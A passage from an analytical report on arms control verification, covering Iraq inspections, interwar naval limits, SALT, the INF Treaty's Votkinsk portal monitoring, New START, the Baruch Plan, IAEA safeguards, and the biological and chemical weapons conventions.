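American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A 2006 CIA review, published by the National Security Archive, faulted the agency's analysts for failing to see events as "a paranoid dictatorship" would. The officials had reason to be suspicious, because Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected, and it planned to resume weapons work once sanctions ended. In the early years, Iraq had both weapons to hide and a regime to protect. Coe and Vaynman's evidence is strongest for the later years.

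They also conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. This goes further than the evidence, because it assumes that the United States would have accepted a disarmed Iraq still ruled by Saddam Hussein, whom it was trying to overthrow.

### Ships, armies and aircraft between the wars

The British Admiralty saw no need for inspectors to check the naval limits because it expected to learn of any new battleship or submarine "from one source or another". French officials agreed that nobody could start building a large ship unnoticed.

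Armies and air forces were harder to count. A country with conscription could expand its army rapidly, and a factory that built airliners could switch to bombers. Inspections could have solved this problem. Allied inspectors had supervised German disarmament after the First World War, and Britain and France thought the supervision had worked.

Britain would not accept the same treatment. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know about it. France might then have lost faith in Britain's promise under the Locarno treaty to help defend it against Germany. American officials feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. The powers made no agreement on land or air forces.

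These internal papers are good evidence because officials gave their reasons in private. Coe and Vaynman also found little support in British and American records for the idea that the powers simply limited offensive weapons and left defensive ones alone. They add that each government tended to use the word "defensive" for the weapons it relied on. The British case does not match the model exactly, since Britain was partly worried about what a friendly country would find out. The naval powers also had other reasons to agree, including the bargain over Pacific bases, so ease of monitoring was not the only difference between ships and aircraft.

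### Satellites and SALT

American and Soviet officials recognised the trade-off from the start of the Cold War. In a 1951 report on disarmament proposals, the CIA observed that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would also reveal more American secrets, and it recommended restricting inspections.

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with each side inspecting the other's territory. The Soviet Union refused. In private, American officials doubted they could accept Soviet inspectors either. The SALT I agreement of 1972 resembled the freeze but relied on satellites instead of inspectors. Satellites could count silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers. This may be partly why SALT I did not cap the number of warheads on each missile.

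Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, emphasise a change in the rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. By 1971 it had moved its missiles into silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still left from well-known sites, so American intelligence could easily tell the two apart. The military balance had also changed, and a freeze would no longer leave the Soviet Union permanently behind, as it would have in 1964. All three changes favoured a deal, so comparing these two negotiations cannot show how much each one mattered.

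### The INF Treaty

Satellites could not verify the INF Treaty of 1987 in the same way, because the missiles it banned were small and sat on mobile launchers, which could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials slowly realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights, and could see stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. Some called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended giving up inspections altogether.

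The negotiators' solution was to watch a factory from outside. The missile plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which was allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railway cars, but the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres.

According to an official history in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the United States could keep up to 30 inspectors at the Votkinsk plant for as long as 13 years. They watched the gate day and night and patrolled the perimeter, but could not enter the plant. When a railway car large enough to hold a banned missile came out, they could weigh and measure it and scan it to find the dimensions of the missile inside. Eight times a year they could have a canister opened and look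 inside. Soviet inspectors had similar rights outside a former rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah, but had no scanner.

The scanner showed whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted one. The Soviet side still watched the scanner closely, and later complained that its images covered several centimetres more than the rules allowed. Besides guarding the gate, the American inspection agency carried out at least 452 inspections under the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

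Soviet leaders had meanwhile changed their minds about inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors in Europe would discover how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The political leaders overruled him. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later wrote that the country had resisted inspections mostly to hide its own inadequacies. Coe and Vaynman infer that the leadership had come to see inspections as embarrassing for the army but not dangerous for the country.

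### New START

New START combined satellite monitoring with declarations and short inspections. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, which include satellites, according to a State Department (2010) fact sheet. Russia and the United States also exchanged data on their missiles, bombers and launchers, updated the database every six months, and notified each other of changes. Inspectors checked samples of what the other side had declared.

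New START allowed 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. On a short-notice visit to a missile base, inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads first, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*).

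Instead of bringing back permanent monitoring at the Votkinsk missile plant, New START required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left, so that American satellites could watch for it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* adds that START I, the 1991 treaty, relied on data from test flights and counted every missile of a type as carrying the maximum number of warheads, without checking how many each one actually carried.

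By early 2019 the United States and Russia had carried out 294 inspections and sent 17,516 notifications under New START, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty*. Russia still complained that it could not verify that converted American launchers could never be returned to nuclear use. The United States replied that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible.

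The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) states that Russia failed to allow inspections from 2022, and stopped supplying notifications and data after declaring the treaty suspended in February 2023. Without inspections, the United States could no longer determine whether Russia had kept to the warhead limit throughout 2022, as the Arms Control Association reported, but thought that Russia was probably under the limit at the end of that year. It also judged that the violations did not threaten its security. The United States could therefore tolerate some uncertainty about warheads in the short term, as the model would allow, because imperfect monitoring can still deter cheating that matters.

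### Dual-use technology

Many weapons share more technology with civilian industry than missiles do. Vaynman and Volpe ask two questions about such technologies. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, given what the equipment looks like, how a state develops and deploys it, and how fast the state could convert it from one use to the other. The answer determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If its use is widespread, inspectors checking one weapon may learn about many others, or about trade secrets.

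| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites. Few obstacles to a deal. | Warships, aircraft, artillery. States rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections. |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Nuclear and chemical technology. Deals may need intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate. | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, spacecraft since 1970. A "dead zone" for arms control. |

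The table shows, for example, why states could accept nuclear safeguards. An inspector in a power station learns little about the rest of a country's defences. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone.

Their best evidence is the history of arms control in space. In 1967 the superpowers agreed to ban nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections, because American intelligence was confident it could recognise a Soviet bomb there. By the late 1970s spacecraft could manoeuvre and dock, so a vehicle that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. Both sides had also come to depend on satellites for navigation, surveillance and commerce.

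Between 1978 and 1989 the superpowers tried and failed three times to ban anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. The United States said it would not use the shuttle as a weapon, but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could help in principle, but that the information they disclosed could "create an unacceptable risk". Hostility alone does not explain the failure, because the two countries signed SALT II in June 1979, while the first set of talks was still under way.

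The wider survey, which covers 24 technologies in 29 episodes, is less conclusive. Five of the episodes fall in the dead zone. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement among those five, and Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their theory because nobody can verify it properly. A failed negotiation would have supported the theory too, so the prediction is hard to refute. Their prediction for technologies that are hard to tell apart but have few uses is also hard to refute, because they treat both the failed missile freeze of 1964 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as consistent with it.

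### Whether domestic politics matters more

Many scholars, including Gallagher, accept that governments worry about espionage but see domestic politics as the greater obstacle. Even a well-designed treaty needs support at home, and opponents can usually argue that its monitoring is too weak. The US Senate's debate over SALT II, for example, centred on whether the government could detect Soviet cheating.

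Coe and Vaynman reply that the trade-off itself causes such disputes. Hawks and doves disagree about how likely a rival is to cheat and how much harm it could do. If inspections were harmless, both governments could end the dispute by adopting whatever level of inspection the most suspicious faction demanded. The dispute continues because the level that would satisfy the hawks in one country is too dangerous for the other.

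This is a good answer to people whose real worry is cheating, but it does not address those who object to the limit itself. Laird and Packard wanted missile defences in 1969 because they expected American technology to win that race. Coe and Vaynman respond that even people who want superiority should prefer to get it cheaply. But a rival would still have to agree to stay inferior, and a ministry or company that depends on weapons contracts may gain nothing from the savings. The model cannot represent these people because it treats each state as a single decision-maker.

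The negotiating record is also hard to interpret. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted on its own territory, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and take the blame. When talks failed in this way, the reason may have been public relations more than the need to protect military secrets.

Politics also affects whose secrets matter. In Iraq, inspections mainly endangered Saddam and the regime, while in the Soviet Union part of the danger was to the generals' reputation. In late 1983, the Pentagon asked a weapons laboratory for ways to monitor factory gates, but the INF Treaty came four years later, after new leaders in Moscow had decided they could accept the army's embarrassment.

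## Giving an international body power over a technology

Inspections leave each state in charge of its own factories. In the 1940s, many scientists and officials thought this arrangement would never be safe for atomic energy and wanted an international body to own the technology. Others went further and called for a world government, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes as uniting all humankind under one political authority.

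### The case for world government

The argument began with three claims about the bomb, which the United States, Britain and Canada endorsed in November 1945. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, took them as its starting point:

- Atomic weapons could destroy cities and their populations on a scale nobody had seen before.
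- No adequate military defence against them existed.
- No country could keep a monopoly, because scientists everywhere knew the basic physics and the industry required was one that many countries were building anyway.

World federalists argued that atomic war would come unless a higher authority took states' weapons away, much as national governments had disarmed private armies. They reasoned that armed states had always gone to war sooner or later. A state existed partly to protect its people, but in their view it could no longer do so by defending its borders and could only threaten revenge. The best-known statement of this argument was *One World or None*, a 1946 collection with essays by Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr and Robert Oppenheimer. Nobel laureates wrote about half of it, according to Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive*.

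Around 1960, even the political realists Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, as Craig recounts in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008). But they could not say how to create one when neither superpower would accept it.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney later revised the argument. He agrees that separate states with nuclear weapons are unsafe, but thinks a world state powerful enough to disarm everyone would also be dangerous. In an interview with Luis Cabrera, he discusses a narrower remedy, in which a global agency would hold part of the launch codes for each country's weapons. No government could then fire them on its own, and the agency would have no weapons itself. In a 2019 essay, Craig objects that illiberal nuclear powers would see this as disguised American domination. He thinks only a true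 world government could permanently end the danger, but that states would reject one that a single country effectively controlled.

The main reply is that deterrence made this unnecessary. The strategist Bernard Brodie argued in 1946 that the purpose of armed forces would now be to prevent wars rather than win them. On this view, states can remain separate and still avoid nuclear war as long as each side can retaliate. Craig acknowledges that most scholars see no need for a fundamental change.

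Eight decades without a nuclear war between great powers support this view, but less strongly than they appear to. If the risk had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through 80 years without such a war would still have been about 45%. The record is therefore strong evidence against predictions of war within a decade or two, but it is not enough to tell whether the system is safe or is moderately dangerous and has been lucky.

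### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, the United Nations set up a 12-member Atomic Energy Commission. To prepare the American position, a committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal chaired the group, which included Oppenheimer. The consultants first studied inspection and decided that it could not work alone.

Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reproduces a chapter arguing that a ban on bombs would depend on each government's good faith, because making fuel for power stations and making explosives for bombs are mostly the same work. A single plant of the type that separated uranium for bombs might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Talented scientists would not want such a dreary job, and inspectors who did no research of their own would fail to recognise new methods.

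The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant. This would make inspection much simpler. If only the Authority could lawfully separate uranium, a national separation plant would be a violation whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that a state that seized those on its soil would not gain a large lead. Nations could still run small research reactors and, under licence, power stations. The Authority would supply these with "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed would be very hard to use in a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that this belief was technically mistaken.

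President Truman gave the job of presenting the plan to Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted. Baruch kept the Authority but gave private industry a larger role in mining and refining, and he added punishment. His speech of 14 June 1946, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), listed five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb
- possessing or separating material suitable for one
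- seizing the Authority's property
- interfering with its work
- running dangerous projects without its licence

Penalties had to be swift because a state that seized a plant might build a bomb within 12 months. Baruch therefore insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto punishment for these offences.

The Authority would take control in stages. Baruch left the details to negotiation, but the letter that Acheson's committee attached to the consultants' report suggested an order:

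1. During the talks, the United States would disclose enough to show that the plan could work. The committee estimated that this might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year.
2. Once the Authority existed, it would receive most of the remaining scientific knowledge. It would start with raw materials, which meant surveying every country's uranium.
3. It would then take over the production plants, along with the practical know-how to run them.
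4. Last of all, it would take over research on explosives and learn how to build a bomb.

The United States promised to stop making bombs and to dispose of its stock once the controls were working, but named no date.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First step | Set up the Authority and survey raw materials | Ban the making, keeping and use of atomic bombs |
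| Existing bombs | United States gives them up once controls work | Owners destroy them within three months |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| Inspection | The Authority's staff can go wherever they need to | Vague at first, later periodic visits to declared plants |
| Punishment | No veto | National laws and the Security Council, with the veto |

The American ambassador in Moscow cabled that the Soviet offer obscured "the basic issue, which is inspection" (Smith (1946), *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*). In July Gromyko told the Commission that inspection was incompatible with sovereignty and could not guarantee peace. The Soviet position then softened a little. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that Moscow seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal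 for permanent international control and special inspection bodies, according to cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, reports that Soviet negotiators later accepted periodic visits to declared plants but offered almost no means of finding secret ones.

At the end of December 1946 the Commission approved a report based largely on the American plan. Ten members voted for it, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Council sent it back in March 1947. The Commission produced two more reports, and admitted deadlock in the second, in May 1948. The Soviet Union vetoed all three reports that summer. It tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped in November.

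### Why the plan failed

American diplomacy was partly to blame. Wu thinks the United States relied too heavily on a technical scheme and paid too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. Zaidi and Dafoe add that Baruch rewrote the consultants' plan partly out of vanity, since he refused to be a "messenger boy". Critics at the time, including Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann, thought Baruch's fight over the veto was pointless. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could punish it only by going to war, whatever the voting rules were.

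The order of steps was a harder problem. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, information about its uranium reserves and about the state of its research. The plan asked it to reveal both while the United States kept its bombs and could still walk away. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, while the Soviet Union had kept a large army in Europe. American officials worried that nothing would offset that army if the United States gave up its bombs first. Any sequence would expose one side before the other, and neither trusted the other to complete its steps.

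It is also doubtful that either government wanted a deal. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others could not arm. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, and some overestimated how many bombs they had. One military plan from January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country owned about seven.

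Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan failed for several reasons, each of which would have been enough on its own. They add the transparency-security trade-off to these reasons, because any inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States would have looked like a mortal threat to Stalin. They think that better-run negotiations would not have saved the plan, and that success would have required a very different world, such as one in which Stalin had died in 1945 or the two powers had been equally strong.

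The paper is persuasive about 1946, though it acknowledges that it has only one case and much better evidence from Washington than from Moscow. Its suggestion about equal strength is open to question. By 1972 the superpowers had roughly equal nuclear forces, and they agreed to count missile launchers, not to hand anything over to an international owner. But by then each had thousands of warheads and an industry to defend, so their agreement does not show what equality would have achieved at the start.

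### The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a much smaller agency, to which the nuclear powers would donate some material for peaceful use. The IAEA opened in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and check that its assistance did not go into weapons. Its statute allows it to store and supply nuclear material, but governments have given it little. The main exception is a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan that countries can buy from if their normal supply fails. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* mentions this fuel bank among the measures that give states nuclear energy without encouraging them to make weapons material.

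The IAEA therefore has few of the powers the Americans proposed in 1946. It owns no uranium mines or power stations, cannot license or forbid a plant, and can enter a country only under an agreement with its government. At first most agreements covered single reactors or shipments, and countries usually signed them because the seller insisted.

The NPT greatly widened the agency's reach, because Article III requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers have no such duty, although all of them have volunteered some civilian sites. Under Article IV, parties have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and under Article VI they promise to negotiate on disarmament.

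Article IV of the NPT does not list any forbidden technologies, so a state may enrich uranium (raise the share of the type that can explode) or reprocess used fuel to extract plutonium, as long as it does so for peaceful purposes and under safeguards. Lilienthal's consultants had wanted to keep these activities out of national hands. The NPT depends on the arrangement they rejected, in which states run the plants and international inspectors check them.

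### How safeguards work

A standard safeguards agreement commits the IAEA to detecting, in good time, the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. For plutonium this is 8 kg, roughly what a state would need for a first bomb, including what it would lose in manufacture. The work proceeds in six steps:

1. Declaration. The state tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and supplies the design of each plant.
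2. Material accounting. The plant's operator records everything that enters or leaves, and usually once a year measures what is there.
3. Seals and cameras. Inspectors seal containers so that nobody can open them unnoticed, and install cameras in places such as fuel ponds. They then do not have to measure the same material again at every visit.
4. Inspection. Inspectors compare the plant's books with the state's reports, count items, check seals and take samples for analysis.
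5. Report to the Board. If the state cannot explain a discrepancy, the director general informs the Board of Governors, on which 35 states sit. The Board can find the state in non-compliance.
6. Referral. The Board reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force if no permanent member vetoes it.

Counting is easy at a power station, where the material comes in large fuel assemblies. Two used assemblies from a typical reactor contain roughly 8 kg of plutonium. Each weighs about half a tonne and is dangerously radioactive, so a camera over the storage pond will usually show whether anyone has moved one.

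Plants that handle plutonium as liquid or powder are harder to check, because every measurement has an error. Suppose that a small plant reports these invented figures for a year:

| Item | Plutonium (kg) |
| --- | --- |
| Stock at the start | 40 |
| Received | + 300 |
| Shipped out | − 290 |
| Stock that should remain | 50 |
| Stock measured at the end | 46 |
| Material unaccounted for | 4 |

The missing 4 kg could be theft, residue in the pipes, or error. Suppose the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 1% of the year's receipts, or 3 kg. If the inspectors want a false alarm in no more than one year in 20, they should raise the alarm only when more than 1.65 standard deviations, about 5 kg, is missing. The 4 kg is below that threshold. If someone had taken 8 kg, the shortfall would exceed the threshold about 85% of the time.

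Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. With the same 1% error, the standard deviation would be 80 kg and the alarm would sound at an apparent loss of about 132 kg. The chance of noticing a loss of 8 kg would be 6%, barely more than the rate of false alarms. The annual accounts would have a 95% chance of revealing a theft only if it exceeded 260 kg, enough for over 30 bombs.

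For this reason the IAEA checks the material balance at such plants more than once a year, monitors them continuously and keeps inspectors on site. It also aims to detect a loss of separated plutonium within about a month, since a prepared state could turn the material into bomb parts in one to three weeks. These measures help, but the arithmetic supports the consultants' view that some plants are much more dangerous than others in national hands.

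### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the NPT and accepted safeguards. Through the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, but went only to the buildings where Iraq had declared nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had much wider powers and, despite Iraqi obstruction, discovered that other buildings on the same site had housed a secret weapons programme. Iraq had been enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. It had also built a larger plant at Tarmiya and was working on gas centrifuges.

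Few of these discoveries reflected errors in the accounts. The inspectors had checked whether declared material was where Iraq said it was, and most of it was. They had no routine way to find out whether the declaration was complete. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had also begun preparing to take highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel and make a bomb before the inspectors noticed, but the war interrupted that work.

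The IAEA already had the right to request special inspections of undeclared sites. It requested one in North Korea in 1993, after samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

In 1997 the Board of Governors approved a stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also report its uranium mines, nuclear research, manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, and the purpose of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site. They can wipe surfaces and test the dust for particles left by enrichment, which are very hard to clean away. The host may cover sensitive equipment during a visit, which eases the trade-off between openness and security.

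Swabs taken in Iran in 2003 picked up highly enriched uranium that did not match Iran's declarations. Iran blamed contaminated second-hand equipment from abroad, and the IAEA later found that this explained most of the particles. Swab sampling can expose a false declaration, but inspectors may need years to establish what happened.

More than 140 states have brought an Additional Protocol into force. It remains voluntary, and Russia and China have rejected American demands to make it a condition for buying nuclear technology, according to the Quincy Institute.

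The last step, referral, still depends on the great powers. The Board sent Iran's case to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. The Quincy Institute argues that Russia and China have since used their seats to obstruct enforcement. A veto matters a good deal when the offender is a smaller state backed by a great power, though Baruch's critics were right that it means little when the offender is itself a great power.

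### Export controls and the complaint of unfairness

Suppliers can also refuse to sell. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978. Members agree not to export listed nuclear items unless the buyer accepts safeguards. After the discoveries in Iraq, they extended the guidelines in 1992 to dual-use goods such as precision machine tools. They also agreed to supply reactors and fuel only to states with safeguards on all their nuclear material. When one member refuses a sale on these grounds, it tells the others so that they do not make the sale instead.

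The Nuclear Suppliers Group is an informal arrangement among 48 governments that works by consensus. Each member enforces the guidelines through its own export laws, and smugglers can exploit the differences between those laws. The network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, which investigators exposed in 2003 and 2004, bought and made centrifuge parts in several countries for customers that included Libya and Iran.

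Many states without nuclear weapons regard the system as unfair. They must open their nuclear industries to inspectors, and suppliers may still refuse to sell to them, while five countries keep their bombs and hold permanent seats on the body that judges violations. In 2008 the suppliers made an exception for India, which had never joined the NPT and had built nuclear weapons. This gave India access to civilian nuclear trade that other countries could get only by giving up the bomb. The lawyer Richard Falk argues that managing nuclear weapons in this way can lead states away from abolishing them.

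Defenders reply that the unequal bargain still benefits states without the bomb, because it restrains their neighbours as well. That is a good reason to stay in the treaty, but the complaint about disarmament remains, because Article VI, like the American offer of 1946, sets no deadline for anyone to give up a weapon.

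## Banning a whole class of weapons

The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else, whereas a ban sets a limit of zero for all its parties. This makes a violation easier to recognise, because a single weapon is enough to prove it. Under New START, an inspector who found a warhead could not tell whether a state was complying without a count of the others.

A ban also requires closer monitoring than a higher limit, as Coe and Vaynman pointed out. Supporters of bans therefore rely partly on stigma, the public's sense that the weapon itself is disgraceful. A government can boast about a missile force that is within a treaty's limits, but a government caught with a banned weapon usually denies having it, and its suppliers and allies have reason to distance themselves from it.

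### The Biological Weapons Convention

Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, rather than listing forbidden germs. A state may let a laboratory keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine but may not store tonnes of it. Because the rule refers to purposes, it also covers organisms that nobody could have made in 1972, but anyone checking compliance has to judge intentions.

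The convention has no inspectors to make that judgement. Each party must outlaw biological weapons on its own territory. Since 1987 the parties have exchanged annual reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but many states do not send them, and diplomats still disagree about whether they have to. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with Russia.

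The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then broke it on a huge scale. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on weapons. The whole weapons programme employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people at its peak, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that from 1984 Biopreparat's main task was to make diseases such as plague resistant to Western antibiotics, and that by 1987 it could produce 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week.

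Other governments had clues about the programme but could not follow them up. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the dispute over the cause lasted more than a decade. Western governments learned the size of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

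Soviet officials may have believed that the United States was cheating too, although it had given up biological weapons in 1969. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, whose work the Federation of American Scientists summarises in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, think this belief helped drive the Soviet programme. Inspectors might have exposed that programme and shown that the American one had ended. Leitenberg and Zilinskas add that outsiders still do not know what has happened inside three Russian military laboratories since 1992.

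### Attempts to add verification

In 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol to add verification to the convention. The draft would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, receive occasional visits and accept investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it. He argued that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put national security and business secrets at risk (USINFO, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). The United States also refused to negotiate a different protocol (Rissanen, *United States Rejects Protocol*, 2001).

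This was the transparency-security trade-off again, along with a complaint that the inspections would not work. Supporters of the draft replied that it only had to make a government doubt that it could keep a weapons programme hidden, not catch every cheat. Both sides had a point. A visit to a declared vaccine plant would probably not have exposed a secret laboratory elsewhere, but inspections would have left a state with many such plants fewer places to hide a weapons programme.

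The talks worked by consensus and stopped once the United States withdrew its support. Some specialists think they would have reached deadlock anyway, because several other states were holding out for concessions that would have weakened the convention.

The parties did not return to verification until 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention. At a session in August 2025, many states supported a further group to design verification measures, according to Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports from the meetings for CBW Events. It would meet for 20 days a year at a cost of about $600,000, roughly 30% of the convention's annual budget.

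In September 2025, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a commentary on the disarmament blog The Trench, found little substance in the proposal. At an American presentation in Geneva that December, officials suggested using AI to fill in the annual reports and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. They mentioned verification only briefly and did not explain how AI would do it.

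The working group had hoped to finish that month but agreed on only about half of its report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). The agreed share rose to 75% in February 2026 and 93.5% in August. The group was further from success than these figures suggest, because the delegates had left the hardest questions until last. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) recorded that in February they were still divided over whether all verification measures must be legally binding. Iran and Russia had raised the most objections in earlier sessions, while in August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding". CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that every agreed paragraph remained provisional until the group accepted the whole text.

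The group had one session left, scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process might implode without agreement (CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026)). Even a full success would only create bodies to advise on science and help poorer members, and a forum for discussing what verification might involve. It would not send out any inspectors.

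### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The 1993 ban on chemical weapons also defines them by purpose, but adds lists of chemicals that inspectors use to decide where to look. The first list, or schedule, contains substances with few uses except as weapons, such as sarin and mustard gas. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these, for research, medicine or protection. The second covers chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts, many of them ingredients for weapons. The third covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics.

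The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, enforces the convention with a staff of about 500.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1975 | 1997 |
| Declarations | Annual reports that many states omit | Compulsory, for weapons and civilian plants |
| Routine inspections | None | At weapons sites and chemical factories |
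| Suspected cheating | Complaint to the Security Council | Short-notice inspection of any site |
| Destruction of stocks | By each state, unsupervised | Under the eyes of inspectors |

The system works in four steps:

1. A state that joins declares any chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and the civilian factories that handle listed chemicals above set amounts.
2. Inspectors check the declared weapons and seal the stores. They then stay at the destruction plant while it burns or neutralises the chemicals, so that nobody can divert any.
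3. Inspectors visit a sample of civilian factories, about 240 a year before the Covid-19 pandemic, to confirm that they make what their owners say.
4. Any party can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory. The accused cannot refuse, although it can cover sensitive equipment. The OPCW's Executive Council, on which 41 states sit, can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

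No state has ever demanded a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal how it knew where to look, and the accused could take several days to let inspectors in, which might be long enough to remove evidence. If inspectors then found nothing, a state that had cheated would appear innocent. The accused could also demand inspections in return. The right to demand an inspection may still deter some cheating, but the threat becomes less credible each year that no state requests one.

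Supervised destruction has a much better record. Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and Russia and the United States held more than nine-tenths of that amount. Both missed the final deadline of 2012. Russia finished destroying its stockpile in 2017, and the United States destroyed the world's last declared chemical weapons in July 2023 at a depot in Kentucky.

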